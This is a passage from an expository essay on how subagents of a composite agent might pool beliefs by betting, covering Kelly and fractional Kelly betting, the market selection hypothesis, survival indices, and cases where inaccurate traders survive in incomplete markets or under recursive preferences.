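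Suppose these five people vote, and the first two form a bloc with one of the traders at 0.4, all three agreeing to vote as most of the bloc prefers. The bloc votes yes and outvotes the other two, so the group reverses its decision although nobody has changed their mind. Under Kelly betting, the bloc would act like one trader with 60% of the money and a belief of about 0.63, and the price would still be 0.52. Subagents therefore have a reason to fight over bloc membership under majority rule but not under Kelly betting.

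Fees can make the boundary matter again. Suppose the outsider pays only 95 cents in winnings for each dollar staked. If Garrabrant placed both his bets, $60 on heads and $40 on tails, he would end up with $117 after heads and $78 after tails. If he cancelled the overlap first and staked only $20 on heads, he would end up with $119 after heads and $80 after tails. He interprets Kelly betting as a bargain between the possible selves who will see heads and tails, but the arithmetic is the same for subagents who disagree, so they should bet with each other before they bet with anyone else.

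Averaging can waste private information, as it did with Mongin's urn. The traders in *Condorcet Markets* start from the same prior and have private signals of known accuracy. Suppose one signal with 80% accuracy favours an event, and three with 60% accuracy oppose it. The traders' beliefs are then 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, which average 0.5. But the signals are independent, so together they slightly favour the event, with odds of 4 to 3.375. The wealth-weighted average treats traders as rival hypotheses, of which at most one is correct, instead of combining their evidence. Airiau and colleagues show that a suitable tax on winnings would push the price in the right direction.

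### A prior from the first day

A composite agent that works this way has a single prior before anyone has won or lost a bet. If its subagents can bet on every event, the opening prices form a mixture of their priors, weighted by starting wealth. These prices also determine what the agent will believe after any possible evidence. In Garrabrant's example, the opening prices already implied a probability of 37/70 for a second head if the first toss came up heads.

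Betting therefore revises the agent's prior but doesn't create it. Someone who knew the subagents' beliefs and starting wealth could calculate the mixture, update it by Bayes' rule and get the same credences without running a market. The market is useful because nobody has to do this calculation or know every subagent's beliefs, and because each subagent takes part willingly.

The traders' starting wealth determines the market's prior. If Garrabrant had started with $150 and his friend with $50, their opening price for heads would have been 47.5% instead of 35%. In the simulation with 100 traders, equal wealth gave the market a roughly uniform prior over frequencies, and after ten successes in 15 trials its price was close to 11/17, or 0.65. Suppose a large crowd with the same beliefs had instead started with wealth distributed according to the prior of the open-minded sceptic, who gave the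 first toss a 1/9 probability of heads. After the same 15 trials, the price would have been 11/24, or 0.46. With the optimist's prior, it would have been 0.75.

Beuoy treats the starting bankrolls as a free choice and suggests, for example, giving Alice $75 and Bob $25. This is reasonable for someone comparing forecasting models, who can decide how much to trust each one. Inside an agent, there may be nobody but the subagents to decide, and each would want all the money.

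An equal split of the starting money depends on how one counts the subagents, so it isn't neutral. If the five traders each start with a fifth of the money, the price is 0.52. If the bloc of three and the remaining pair each start with half, the price is 0.49. Regrouping the traders after the money is divided doesn't change the price, but dividing it equally requires first deciding which groups count as subagents.

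How long the starting shares matter depends on how different the forecasts are. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. One trader believes this, but starts with a millionth of the wealth of another trader, who believes the chance is 10%. The accurate trader's log score is higher by 0.75 per toss on average, so its wealth should catch up after about 18 tosses. If the richer trader believed the chance was 59%, catching up would take about 67,000 tosses. But the starting shares would then hardly affect the price, because the two traders nearly agree. Starting shares matter most when the subagents disagree strongly about something they will observe only a few times.

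### Betting less than the full amount

Many gamblers stake only a fraction of what Kelly's formula recommends, such as a half or a quarter. Bill Benter, a professional gambler, did this to limit the damage from errors in his own estimates, according to *KellyBench*. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that fractional Kelly betting is also a way of deferring to the market. If λ is the fraction, the stake is

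λ(p − m)/(1 − m)

which is the full Kelly stake for someone whose probability is λp + (1 − λ)m. At λ = 1 the trader ignores the price, and at λ = 0 the trader accepts it completely and doesn't bet. A trader who has seen 20 tosses of a coin, and thinks the price reflects 80 others, has a Bayesian reason to set λ at 0.2.

Some deference to the market price is often wise, although nobody would trade if everyone always accepted it. Beygelzimer and co-authors mention an online sports-prediction contest in which the simple average of all the forecasts beat 99.7% of participants. Subagents that share all their observations have less reason to defer, because the price contains no evidence that they lack, but they might still defer if they doubt their own reasoning.

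When traders defer to different degrees, the price is still an average of their beliefs, but each belief is weighted by the trader's wealth times λ. A rich but unsure subagent can therefore affect the price less than a poorer, confident one.

When all traders use the same λ, the price is the ordinary wealth-weighted average, but wealth moves more slowly. Each trader's new share is λ times the share Bayes' rule would give, plus (1 − λ) times the old share. If Garrabrant and his friend had bet only with each other, at their price of 35% and with λ = ½, heads would have raised Garrabrant's share from 50% to 68% instead of 86%, and the price of heads on the next toss would have risen to 44% instead of 53%.

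Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 such traders with λ at 0.2, for an event that again happened half the time. After 150 rounds, in which the event happened 69 times, wealth was much more evenly spread than it would have been under Bayes' rule. The price also kept fluctuating after the observed frequency had settled. It closely followed a frequency that gave each result 4% less weight with every later round, which halved the result's weight after about 17 rounds. The researchers chose the 4% by hand to fit the data. An agent made of such traders has a precise credence at any time, but it doesn't update by Bayes' rule. If the frequency is constant, the agent never becomes as confident as the evidence justifies. This behavior would be more useful if the frequency changed over time.

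Garrabrant explains half-Kelly betting by splitting the bettor into two parts with half the money each. One part makes full Kelly bets on the bettor's own opinion, and the other accepts the market price and never bets. Suppose someone with $100 thinks heads is 60% likely and can bet at even odds. The betting part has $50 and stakes 20% of it, or $10. After heads it has $60, and the other part still has $50. If each part kept its own money, the next stake would be 20% of $60, or $12. But a half-Kelly bettor stakes 10% of the total of $110, or $11, which is what the betting part would stake if it first gave $5 to the other part, leaving each with $55.

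A Bayesian would not make this transfer, because the win is evidence that the bettor's opinion is better than the market's. Garrabrant makes it because he doesn't fully trust his reasoning or his ability to update correctly. On that view, a run of wins may be weaker evidence than the winner thinks, so it makes sense to keep making the transfer to preserve some deference.

Beygelzimer and co-authors propose a rule for choosing λ that amounts to letting each of the two parts keep its own winnings and losses. A trader who starts with half the money in each part can never lose more than half of it, because the part that accepts the market price doesn't bet. If the trader's own opinion keeps beating the market, the part that bets ends up with nearly all the money, and λ approaches 1. A subagent that follows this rule and predicts well will therefore eventually stop deferring to the market and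 bet at full strength.

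## Market selection: when inaccurate traders lose all their wealth

When everyone is a Kelly bettor, wealth moves between traders exactly as probability moves under Bayes' rule. But most traders aren't Kelly bettors. They dislike risk to different degrees, and they spend some of their money instead of reinvesting it all. The market selection hypothesis is that inaccurate traders still vanish under these conditions. A trader vanishes if its share of the wealth tends to zero, and otherwise survives.

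Economists have proved the market selection hypothesis for a fairly idealised market. If two traders with fixed beliefs are equally patient, the less accurate one eventually loses all their wealth, however small the difference in accuracy and whatever their attitudes to risk. Among subagents, the more accurate one would take over, though the same mathematics shows that this can be very slow.

### From firms to forecasters

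The market selection hypothesis started as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profits. Critics objected that managers have neither the information nor the tools to do so. Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953 replied that firms which happen to behave like profit maximisers will grow, and the others will run out of money. Alchian's version was more careful, and Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote his comparison with a race, which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners loaf. In the 1960s, Paul Cootner and Eugene Fama applied similar reasoning to investors. If some investors consistently forecast better than the rest, they will get richer, and their forecasts will have more effect on prices.

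Tjalling Koopmans argued in 1957 that economists who rely on selection should model it instead of assuming its result. Not all of the models that followed supported Friedman. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) describes one by Dutta and Radner in which a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends is almost certain to fail eventually, because it pays out money it would have needed to survive a run of losses.

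In Blume and Easley's first model of traders, from 1992, if everyone saves the same share of their wealth, a trader who has correct beliefs and maximises expected log wealth (a Kelly bettor) ends up with all the wealth. But Sandroni (2000) notes in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* that if nobody bets this way, the richest traders need not be the most accurate. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and two traders each split all their money between heads and tails at even odds. One knows the true chance but is bolder than a Kelly bettor, with a marginal utility of one divided by the square root of wealth, and so puts 69% on heads. The other is a Kelly bettor who wrongly believes the chance is 65%, and so puts 65% on heads. Wealth grows fastest with 60% on heads, and 65% is closer to that than 69%, so the trader with the wrong belief gets richer.

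Sandroni let traders choose how much to save as well as how to bet. He proved that if all traders are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, only those with correct beliefs survive. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended this result to every Pareto-optimal way of dividing a bounded quantity of goods.

### Patience minus error

Their theorem assumes that traders live forever and maximise the expected sum of their utility over time, with each trader discounting future utility at a constant rate. Traders are averse to risk, and their marginal utility grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The theorem also assumes that the total quantity of goods in each round stays between two fixed positive limits, and that the market is complete, which means that traders can bet on every distinguishable future event.

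Competitive trading in a complete market leads to a Pareto-optimal allocation, so Gollier's condition for sharing money efficiently applies, with an extra factor for discounting. After any history of t rounds, the product

w × β^t × P(history) × u′(c)

must be the same for every trader. Here w is the trader's Pareto weight, β is its discount factor (how much it values utility in the next round relative to utility now), P(history) is the probability it gave to everything that has happened, and u′(c) is its marginal utility from what it consumes. For traders A and B, this means that

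u_B′(c_B) / u_A′(c_A) = (w_A / w_B) × (β_A / β_B)^t × P_A(history) / P_B(history)

Suppose that the rounds are independent and that each trader has a fixed belief about the chances in each one. By the law of large numbers, the logarithm of the right-hand side then grows in the long run by an average of

(ln β_A − D_A) − (ln β_B − D_B)

per round, where D is the relative entropy of the truth with respect to the trader's belief. Blume and Easley call ln β − D the trader's survival index.

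If A's index is higher, the ratio of B's marginal utility to A's grows without limit. A can never consume more than the total, which is bounded, so A's marginal utility can't shrink to zero. B's marginal utility must therefore grow without limit, which happens only if B's consumption tends to zero.

Attitudes to risk appear only on the left-hand side of the equation. They affect how much B consumes at a given ratio of marginal utilities, but if the ratio grows without limit, B's consumption tends to zero whatever B's attitude to risk.

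Blume and Easley's 2007 article explains this more intuitively. Suppose A is certain that it will rain on 60% of days in the long run, and B is certain of 70%. Each gives zero probability to the infinite sequences of weather that the other expects. B will therefore sell A everything B would have consumed in a world with 60% rain, in return for more in a world with 70% rain. B's attitude to risk doesn't matter, because B considers the world with 60% rain impossible and so sees no risk in giving up wealth there. The sceptic and the optimist watching the coin were open-minded enough not to rule out each other's futures, so both could keep some influence.

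### How slowly small errors cost money

Suppose it really does rain on 60% of days, and that A and B are equally patient and have logarithmic utility. Each wet day multiplies B's wealth relative to A's by 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, and each dry day multiplies it by 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The log of B's relative wealth therefore changes by an average of

0.6 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.4 × ln(0.3/0.4) = −0.0226

per day. The log of 1,000 is 6.91, so it takes B about 6.91/0.0226 = 306 days to become a thousand times poorer relative to A. Luck can hide this for a while. If they start with equal wealth, B has about a 13% chance of being ahead after 100 days and a 3% chance after 306.

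The table gives the same calculation for other beliefs that B might have.

| B's probability of rain | Average loss in log wealth per round | Rounds until B is 1,000 times poorer relative to A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.311 | 22 |
| 0.80 | 0.105 | 66 |
| 0.70 | 0.0226 | 306 |
| 0.65 | 0.0054 | 1,282 |
| 0.61 | 0.00021 | about 33,000 |

For small errors, the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error. If the true probability is 60% and there is one bet a day, a trader who believes 61% would need about 90 years to lose what a trader who believes 70% loses in ten months. Large errors can also last if the traders rarely settle a bet. A trader who believes 90% becomes a thousand times poorer in 22 rounds, which takes about three weeks when betting on daily weather and 88 years when betting on elections held every four years.

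B's attitude to risk also affects how fast B's consumption falls. If B's marginal utility is one divided by the square of consumption, B is more cautious than with logarithmic utility and bets less. Once A has nearly everything, B's consumption falls half as fast as with logarithmic utility, and the thousandfold loss takes about 612 days instead of 306.

Patience can outweigh accuracy. If A's discount factor is 0.95 and B's is 0.98, their survival indices are −0.051 and −0.043. B loses less wealth through its error than A does by spending more now, so A's share of wealth tends to zero even though its beliefs are correct, and the price of rain tends to B's 70%. A subagent that cares a lot about the distant future could similarly gain influence by conceding present decisions.

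### The least wrong trader

Even when traders are equally patient, the survivor only has to be more accurate than its rivals. Suppose it rains on 60% of days and there are two traders. The first believes the chance of rain is 50% and has two thirds of the money, and the second believes it is 80% and has the rest. The market opens at the correct price of 60%. But the first trader's belief is closer to the truth, with a relative entropy of 0.020 compared with 0.105 for the second, so the first trader eventually takes all the money and the price falls to 50%.

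In this case, trading makes the group's forecast worse. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, distinguish between balancing traders' opinions, which can produce a price more accurate than any one trader's belief, and selecting among them. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* argues that in standard models, market selection destroys the benefit of balancing, because opposite biases can't cancel out once only one trader is left. A composite agent whose parts have opposite biases might therefore be better off if they traded less, although their shares of wealth would have to be roughly right, and they would still want to bet.

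### Traders who learn

So far, each trader has had a fixed belief. Blume and Easley also considered traders who learn by Bayes' rule. They showed that, all else equal, selection favours Bayesians whose prior includes the truth and, among these, those with smaller parameter spaces, meaning fewer unknown quantities to estimate.

Blume and Easley's 2008 survey explains why. A trader who has to estimate d quantities falls behind one who already knows them. After t rounds, the gap in total log score is about (d/2) × ln t, plus a bounded amount. The gap per round tends to zero, so their forecasts become practically the same, but the total gap grows without limit.

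Suppose each day is dry, drizzly or stormy. Cara assumes drizzle and storms are equally likely, and estimates only how often it is wet. Dan has the same prior as Cara about wet days, but he also estimates what fraction of them are stormy, and he starts with a uniform prior over that fraction. If drizzle and storms each occur on 20% of days, and they start with equal wealth and bet by Kelly's rule, Cara will typically be about 5 times as rich as Dan after 100 days, 50 times after 10,000 and 500 times after a million.

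Dan never makes a mistake in his reasoning, and his forecasts converge to Cara's, but he still loses all his wealth in the long run. Their opinions merge only in the weaker, day-to-day sense. If Cara and Dan were subagents with the same goals, it would soon hardly matter which of them was in charge. But if their goals differed, Dan would lose his say over the agent's goals to Cara, even though they had come to agree about the weather.

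Cara wins only because her assumption is exactly right. If drizzle occurred on 21% of days and storms on 19%, she would still typically be almost five times as rich as Dan after 100 days. But after 10,000 days Dan would be about three times as rich as her, and in the long run her share of their wealth would shrink toward zero.

### Regret and survival

Traders can also learn without a prior. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares Bayesians with no-regret learners, algorithms that adjust their bets according to how well different bets would have paid. An algorithm's regret here is the log wealth it would have gained from the best fixed division of its money between the outcomes, chosen with hindsight, minus the log wealth it actually gained. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round tends to zero, whatever the outcomes are.

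In Easley and colleagues' model, all traders face the same prices and reinvest everything. For any two traders A and B, the log of the ratio of A's wealth to B's equals B's regret minus A's, plus a constant for their starting wealth, because the prices and the hindsight benchmark cancel out. So a trader survives if and only if its regret stays within a constant of every rival's.

Even a trader who knows the true chances has some regret, because the observed frequencies will differ slightly from the true ones. With S possible outcomes, the expected regret approaches (S − 1)/2, which is one half for a bet on rain. A Kelly market's price can trail its best trader by only a limited amount, and the same limit applies to any Bayesian with a finite list of models that includes the truth. If the Bayesian starts with the same wealth as the informed trader and initially considers three models equally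 likely, it always has at least a third of the informed trader's wealth, and so survives.

Two such Bayesians can also both survive. In one simulation, the true chance of an outcome was 70%. One trader considered chances of 60%, 70% and 80% equally likely, and the other gave equal weight to those three and 50%. The first gave the truth a prior probability of 1/3 and the second gave it 1/4, so their wealth should settle at a ratio of 4 to 3. By then they make the same forecasts.

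No-regret learners do worse. The best algorithms guarantee regret that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, which computer scientists consider a strong result. But their regret still grows without limit, while the Bayesian's doesn't, so the learners vanish. If two learners both have logarithmic regret but one's is larger by a constant factor, that one vanishes too. One of these algorithms bets exactly like a Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over all possible frequencies. If it rains on 60% of days and this trader and A start with equal wealth, this trader will typically have about 1/800 as much money as A after a million days.

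The Bayesian's advantage depends on having the true model on its list. Without it, the Bayesian becomes certain of the closest model and keeps losing a little in every round. Its regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and its share of the wealth falls towards zero against any no-regret learner, however small the error. Easley and colleagues simulated a million rounds in which the true chance was again 70%. The Bayesian's options were 80%, 90% and 30%. Its rival chose among 70%, 90% and 30%, using a standard algorithm that tries each option and increasingly favours those that have done best. During the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian had at least half the money about half the time. In the last 500,000 rounds, its rival had nearly all the money almost all the time.

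This is a serious weakness of internal betting for a composite agent, because a market of Kelly bettors with fixed beliefs acts like such a Bayesian. If all the subagents are slightly wrong, their trading will make the agent act on the least wrong opinion, and an outsider who learns more flexibly can gradually take the agent's money.

Easley and colleagues estimate how long a slightly wrong trader keeps at least half of the money on average. If its best model is off by ε, this time is at most on the order of 1/ε² against a Bayesian whose candidate models include the true one, 1/ε³ against a learner with logarithmic regret, and 1/ε⁴ against a slower learner whose regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds. A trader whose best model is off by one percentage point could therefore be ahead for thousands of rounds.

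Small mistakes in updating can be just as damaging, even if they cancel out on average. Suppose a Bayesian trader has the true model on its list. In a random half of the rounds, it gives the new observation 10% too much weight and its previous opinion 10% too little, and in the other half it does the reverse. One mistake of each kind leaves older evidence with 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of its proper weight, so evidence typically loses half its weight after about 140 rounds. The trader's opinion therefore never settles, as with the market of fractional Kelly bettors. Easley and colleagues prove that any such noise, however slight, makes regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

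### Keeping a minority alive

An exact Bayesian can also adapt too slowly if the world changes. Suppose it rains on 75% of days for 600 days and then on 25% of days for 300 days, and the trader has two models, one giving a 75% chance of rain each day and the other 25%. After the first 600 days, the odds in favour of the first model are about 3^300 to 1. It takes 600 days of the new weather to undo this, so the trader is still betting on rain after all 900 days.

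Easley and colleagues propose a small change to Bayes' rule. After the update in round t, the trader adds 1/t² to the probability of every model and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. After 600 days, the second model has a probability of at least about 1/360,000, and it catches up with the first in about 23 days of the new weather. The additions shrink quickly, so they do little harm if the world never changes. In that case, the total regret stays below a constant with high probability, and the trader still survives against someone who knows the truth. If the world changes a fixed number of times, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

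In an internal market, this would mean giving every subagent a small, equal grant after each round. Despite these grants, the share of each inaccurate subagent still tends to zero as long as the world stays the same, so by the usual definition it vanishes. But it keeps enough wealth to regain a larger share fairly quickly if its opinion becomes correct.

The grants don't help if no subagent has the right model. For this case, Easley and colleagues suggest starting as a Bayesian while simulating a no-regret learner on the same data, then switching permanently to the learner if the Bayesian falls too far behind. The allowed gap grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so bad luck rarely triggers the switch. Expected regret stays bounded if the prior includes the truth. Otherwise, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

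### A test with the Monty Hall problem

*Are biased beliefs fit to survive?* (Kendall and Oprea, 2018) tested the hypothesis in the laboratory using the Monty Hall problem. In this puzzle, a player chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens an empty door from the other two and lets the player switch to the remaining one. Switching wins two thirds of the time, but most people think the chance is one half.

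The subjects divided their wealth between consumption and two securities whose values depended on a problem of this kind. Kendall and Oprea wanted to know whether biased traders would invest enough more than unbiased ones to survive despite their errors. By the survival index, a Kelly bettor who believes a probability is one half when it is two thirds loses about 0.057 in log wealth per round relative to someone who is right, and so falls behind by a factor of a thousand in about 122 rounds. To make up for this, the biased trader would have to reinvest about 6% more than the unbiased one in every round.

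In the main treatment, by contrast, most subjects formed severely biased beliefs and also consumed too much, while the minority with unbiased beliefs consumed close to the optimal amount. The biased subjects therefore had two disadvantages, and Kendall and Oprea conclude that this strongly supports the market selection hypothesis. But the theorems don't predict that inaccurate traders will also overspend. People who can solve the puzzle may also be better at planning their spending, and there is no particular reason to expect the same of subagents.

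## When inaccurate traders survive and disagreement lasts

A trader with wrong beliefs loses everything to an equally patient trader only if the other's beliefs are more accurate, the two can bet on every event, their total resources stay within fixed limits, and both weigh risk and delay in the standard way. If any of these conditions fails, the trader with wrong beliefs can keep some wealth for good, and in some cases ends up with all the wealth.

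### Traders who are equally wrong

Suppose A still believes that it rains on 60% of days and B on 70%, but the truth is 65.1%. Their beliefs are then equally far from the truth in relative entropy, so the log of their wealth ratio follows a random walk with no drift.

Neither trader dies out, but their shares of the wealth never settle. If they start with equal wealth, the chance that one has more than 99% of the money is about 3% after 100 days, 49% after 1,000 and 83% after 10,000. The lead keeps changing hands forever, but the waits between changes get longer and longer. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* finds the same result in a continuous-time model, where two equally wrong traders both survive but no stable distribution of wealth exists.

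A composite agent made of A and B would act on a probability close to 60% for a long time, then close to 70%, and so on. A and B would take over temporarily in turn, more than they would maintain a steady spread of opinion. Two parts are unlikely to be equally wrong, but a near tie looks like an exact tie for a very long time. If it rains on exactly 65% of days, A is slightly more accurate and must win in the end. With one bet a day, it would take about 500 years for A's expected lead to match the typical effect of luck.

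### Bets that nobody can place

Suppose 60% of days are dry, 20% drizzly and 20% stormy. Eve is right about dry days but thinks 39% of days are stormy and only 1% drizzly. If she could bet on storms, a Kelly bettor with correct beliefs would typically become a thousand times richer than her in about 15 days. But if the only tickets are for wet and dry days, she bets exactly as she would if she knew the truth, and she keeps her share of the wealth.

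A market is incomplete when it has fewer independent securities than possible outcomes. Blume and Easley gave two examples of incomplete markets in which selection fails. Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, proved more generally that for any trader who survives in an incomplete market, other beliefs would lead to the same trades and survival, and some of those beliefs never merge with the truth. This is because the trader's choices give too few equations to determine the trader's probabilities.

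Eve's error doesn't affect anyone, but Coury and Sciubba also show that a surviving trader's errors can change prices, even if the trader is less patient than the others. Suppose the only security is a bond that pays $1 next year. A patient trader with a steady income values it at $0.95. Fay has logarithmic utility and a discount factor of only 0.90. She earns $100 this year, and next year she is equally likely to earn $125 or $80. If she knew those chances, she would value the bond at about $0.92 and would want to borrow. If she instead thinks she is 57% likely to earn $80, she values the bond at $0.95 and doesn't trade. As long as her pessimism offsets her impatience, she lives on her own income and survives. If she learned the true chances, she would start borrowing and the price of the bond would fall.

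This seems the most likely way for disagreement to last within a composite agent, because its parts can only bet on events that one of them has thought to write a contract for. Some disagreements would remain even if they wrote every contract they could think of. Missing contracts can also leave the agent with an imprecise credence. If Eve shares an agent with someone who knows the true chances, their bets on rain give the agent a single price for rain, but don't determine whether it should treat storms as 20% likely, 39% likely or something in between.

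### Saving more when prices look wrong

Risk aversion measures how much someone dislikes uncertainty about what they will have at a given time. The intertemporal elasticity of substitution measures how readily they move consumption from one time to another. If it is 2, raising the return on saving by one percentage point makes their planned consumption grow about two points faster. In the standard theory, each is the inverse of the other, so someone with a risk aversion of 3 must have an elasticity of 1/3. Economists also use recursive preferences, which allow the two to vary independently.

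Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, showed that this freedom undermines market selection. When risk aversion is greater than the inverse of the elasticity, a trader with less accurate beliefs can survive alongside a more accurate one, or even take over, for a wide range of plausible parameters. QuantEcon shows that two traders with the same preferences can both survive only if risk aversion is greater than the inverse of the elasticity. If it is smaller, which trader ends up with all the wealth may depend on luck. If the two are equal, the more accurate trader wins, as in the standard theory.

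In one of QuantEcon's examples, one trader knows the growth rate of total resources, and the other, an optimist, overestimates it by half a percentage point per period. Suppose both have a risk aversion of 3, and the optimist has almost no wealth left. The table shows the growth rate of the optimist's wealth minus that of the accurate trader's, in percentage points per period.

| Source of the difference | Elasticity of about 1.5 | Elasticity of 1/3 (standard) |
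| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra return from holding more of the risky asset | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Cost of a more volatile portfolio | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| Saving | +0.76 | −1.03 |
| Total | +0.75 | −1.04 |

The optimist expects a high return on its investments. This leads it to save more if its elasticity is above 1, but to feel richer and spend more if its elasticity is below 1. At an elasticity of 1.5, the optimist therefore recovers whenever it gets close to ruin. The accurate trader also recovers when it is nearly ruined, because prices then reflect the optimist's beliefs and the accurate trader sees a chance to profit. Its wealth then grows about 1.7 points faster than the optimist's.

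At this elasticity, both survive if risk aversion is between about 1.5 and 10.7. Above that range, the optimist ends up with everything because cautious traders pay so much to avoid risk. A pessimist can also survive, but under a much narrower range of conditions.

In *Survival in Speculative Markets*, Dindo (2019) found similar failures in discrete time, including with more than two traders. He attributes them to errors that can offset each other. A trader who is more cautious than a Kelly bettor stakes too little for its wealth to grow as fast as possible, and optimism raises the stake.

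For a subagent, saving would mean giving up influence over present decisions to have more later. If a subagent saved more when it thought the rest of the agent was more mistaken, it could be impossible to eliminate. Being part of an agent doesn't make the standard link between risk and delay any more likely to hold, so market selection is less secure here than it might seem from the range of attitudes to risk it covers.

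### Growing richer and more cautious

When total resources are bounded, the less accurate trader's consumption tends to zero. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) showed that this need not happen when resources grow and relative risk aversion rises with wealth. Relative risk aversion is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by 1%.

Suppose two traders start with equal Pareto weights, and each trader's marginal utility falls by 63%, or a factor of e, with each extra unit consumed above the first. As long as both consume more than one unit, the gap between the winner's and the loser's consumption, in units, equals the winner's lead in log score. If this lead grows by 1 a year and the traders share a fixed total of 100 units, the loser consumes 25% of the total after 50 years and 0.3% after 100. If the total instead starts at 100 units and grows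 by 5% a year, the loser consumes about 48% after 50 years and almost 50% after 100. The traders still disagree as much as they did at the start, but the gap in their consumption becomes tiny compared with the total.

Under mild assumptions about utility, the inaccurate trader's survival depends on whether risk aversion or the accurate trader's lead in log score grows faster. If resources grow exponentially and the lead grows steadily, the inaccurate trader survives if risk aversion grows faster than the logarithm of consumption and vanishes if it grows more slowly. Kogan and colleagues prove that the inaccurate trader vanishes if relative risk aversion stays below some limit, however much resources grow.

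This exception doesn't apply to subagents that care only about their share of influence, since the shares always add up to 1. It could apply if they divide something that grows, such as the agent's money, and have easily satisfied goals. For example, a subagent that wants little more than a quiet room and some paint will bet only a small fraction of a large fortune, so it loses little if it is wrong.

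### Crowds of traders

With more than two traders, comparing them in pairs can fail to show that one of them vanishes. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, gives an example with a fair coin. Gil believes the probability of heads is 2/3 and Hal believes it is 1/3, so they are equally wrong and the lead keeps changing. Iris copies whichever of them is ahead and uses 1/2 when they are level. If all three are Kelly bettors, Iris vanishes, even though her forecast for the next toss is never worse than Gil's or Hal's and is sometimes exactly right.

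Whenever Gil and Hal are tied, Iris gives the next result a probability of 1/2, while whichever of them then takes the lead had given it 2/3. She copies the leader until the next tie, so she never makes up the loss, and her wealth relative to theirs falls by a quarter from one tie to the next. On average, 10,000 tosses produce about 80 ties, and 80 ties would divide her relative wealth by about ten billion.

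Comparing Iris with Gil or Hal alone doesn't show that she vanishes, because she keeps becoming richer than Gil at some times and richer than Hal at others. Massari therefore compares each trader with the market. If the traders are equally patient and their total resources are bounded, a trader vanishes if and only if the probability it gave to the whole history tends to zero relative to the probability given by a Bayesian mixture of all the traders' beliefs. A subagent that always sides with whichever part is in charge could lose its influence in the same way as Iris.

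Adding a third trader can also change which of the other two does better. Suppose a Kelly bettor believes that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a more cautious trader with a risk aversion of 5 believes it does so 70% of the time. If only these two trade, the Kelly bettor ends up with everything. If someone who knows that the coin is fair joins them, both lose, but the Kelly bettor's consumption shrinks by about 2.0% per toss and the cautious trader's by about 1.7%. If the winner's model later stopped working, the remaining subagent with the most influence might therefore not be the next most accurate.

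In very large crowds, the market can even select against correct beliefs. In Massari (2014), *Market Selection in Large Economies... Its just a matter of Luck!*, an urn starts with one white ball and one red ball. After each draw, the ball goes back in with another of the same colour. The skilled traders know this, so they always have the right probability for the next draw. Every other trader is certain that the chance of red is some fixed number, and a continuum of these traders covers every number between 0 and 1. If all the traders are less risk averse than a Kelly bettor, the skilled ones vanish.

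The winners are the traders whose fixed estimate happens to match the share of red that the urn settles on, which nobody could have known in advance. While the skilled traders are still learning that share, those with fixed estimates save more to exploit prices they think are wrong, and wealth moves quickly to the ones whose estimates happen to be right. The price still becomes accurate in the long run, because the traders left with the money have beliefs close to the observed frequency.

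With finitely many traders, skilled traders don't vanish, but they can lose most of their wealth. Suppose half the money belongs to 100 dogmatic traders, one of them more accurate than the rest, and half to Bayesians who begin by considering those 100 beliefs equally likely. The Bayesians end up with about 1% of the wealth if everyone has a risk aversion of 1/2, and about 91% if it is 2. In a composite agent, a subagent that learns well could therefore lose most of its influence to subagents that never learn, even though the agent's forecasts would still converge to the truth.

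### Moving prices without wealth

A trader's beliefs can affect prices even after its share of wealth has become negligible. Kogan and colleagues give an example in which the loser's consumption keeps fluctuating within fixed limits while total consumption grows, so the loser's share tends to zero. But the winner is so risk averse that these small fluctuations still change its marginal utility, and therefore prices.

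Massari's analysis of a trader who always believes the market price leads to a case in which all the traders are more risk averse than a Kelly bettor, and two equally wrong traders keep overtaking each other in wealth. The trader who follows the price saves more than they do and eventually takes all the wealth. But it contributes no opinion of its own, so the price remains an average of the other two traders' beliefs, weighted by their relative wealth. If an agent's subagents traded this way, a completely deferential one could gain all the influence, and the agent's opinion would still swing between the beliefs of the other two.

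*Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* (Majumdar, 2026) studies an investor whose errors about economic growth change over time and who trades with an investor who is always right. Her share of consumption tends to zero if and only if the running total of her squared errors grows without limit, so optimistic and pessimistic errors both add to the total. But her weight in the price of a bond depends on the plain sum of her errors up to the date the bond pays, so optimism in one decade can cancel pessimism in another.

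In one example, she starts with 5% of consumption and alternates between optimism and pessimism over a 20-year cycle. Her wealth relative to the other investor's typically falls by a factor of a thousand in about 300 years. Yet her forecast has a weight of between 4.4% and 5.7% in today's price of a bond that pays in 1,000 years, depending on where in the cycle the payment falls. This is because the investors trade that bond today, when she still has money. By year 1,000, her forecast would have almost no weight in the price of a new bond.

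Lasting pessimism has a stronger effect, since a pessimist values a guaranteed payment in the distant future more highly. In Majumdar's main example, the investor again starts with 5%, and her pessimism fades but never ends. Her weight is 6.7% for a bond that pays in 30 years, and it approaches 100% as the payment date moves further away. But it reaches 50% only for a bond that pays in about 2,000 years, and by then her share of consumption would typically have fallen from 5% to about 4.2%.

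The example of the investor with the 20-year cycle is the more practical one for a composite agent. When the agent commits to a long-term plan, it weights its parts by their current influence. A part that will almost certainly lose its influence can therefore still affect decisions about the distant future if the agent makes them early.

### Parts that benefit from each other

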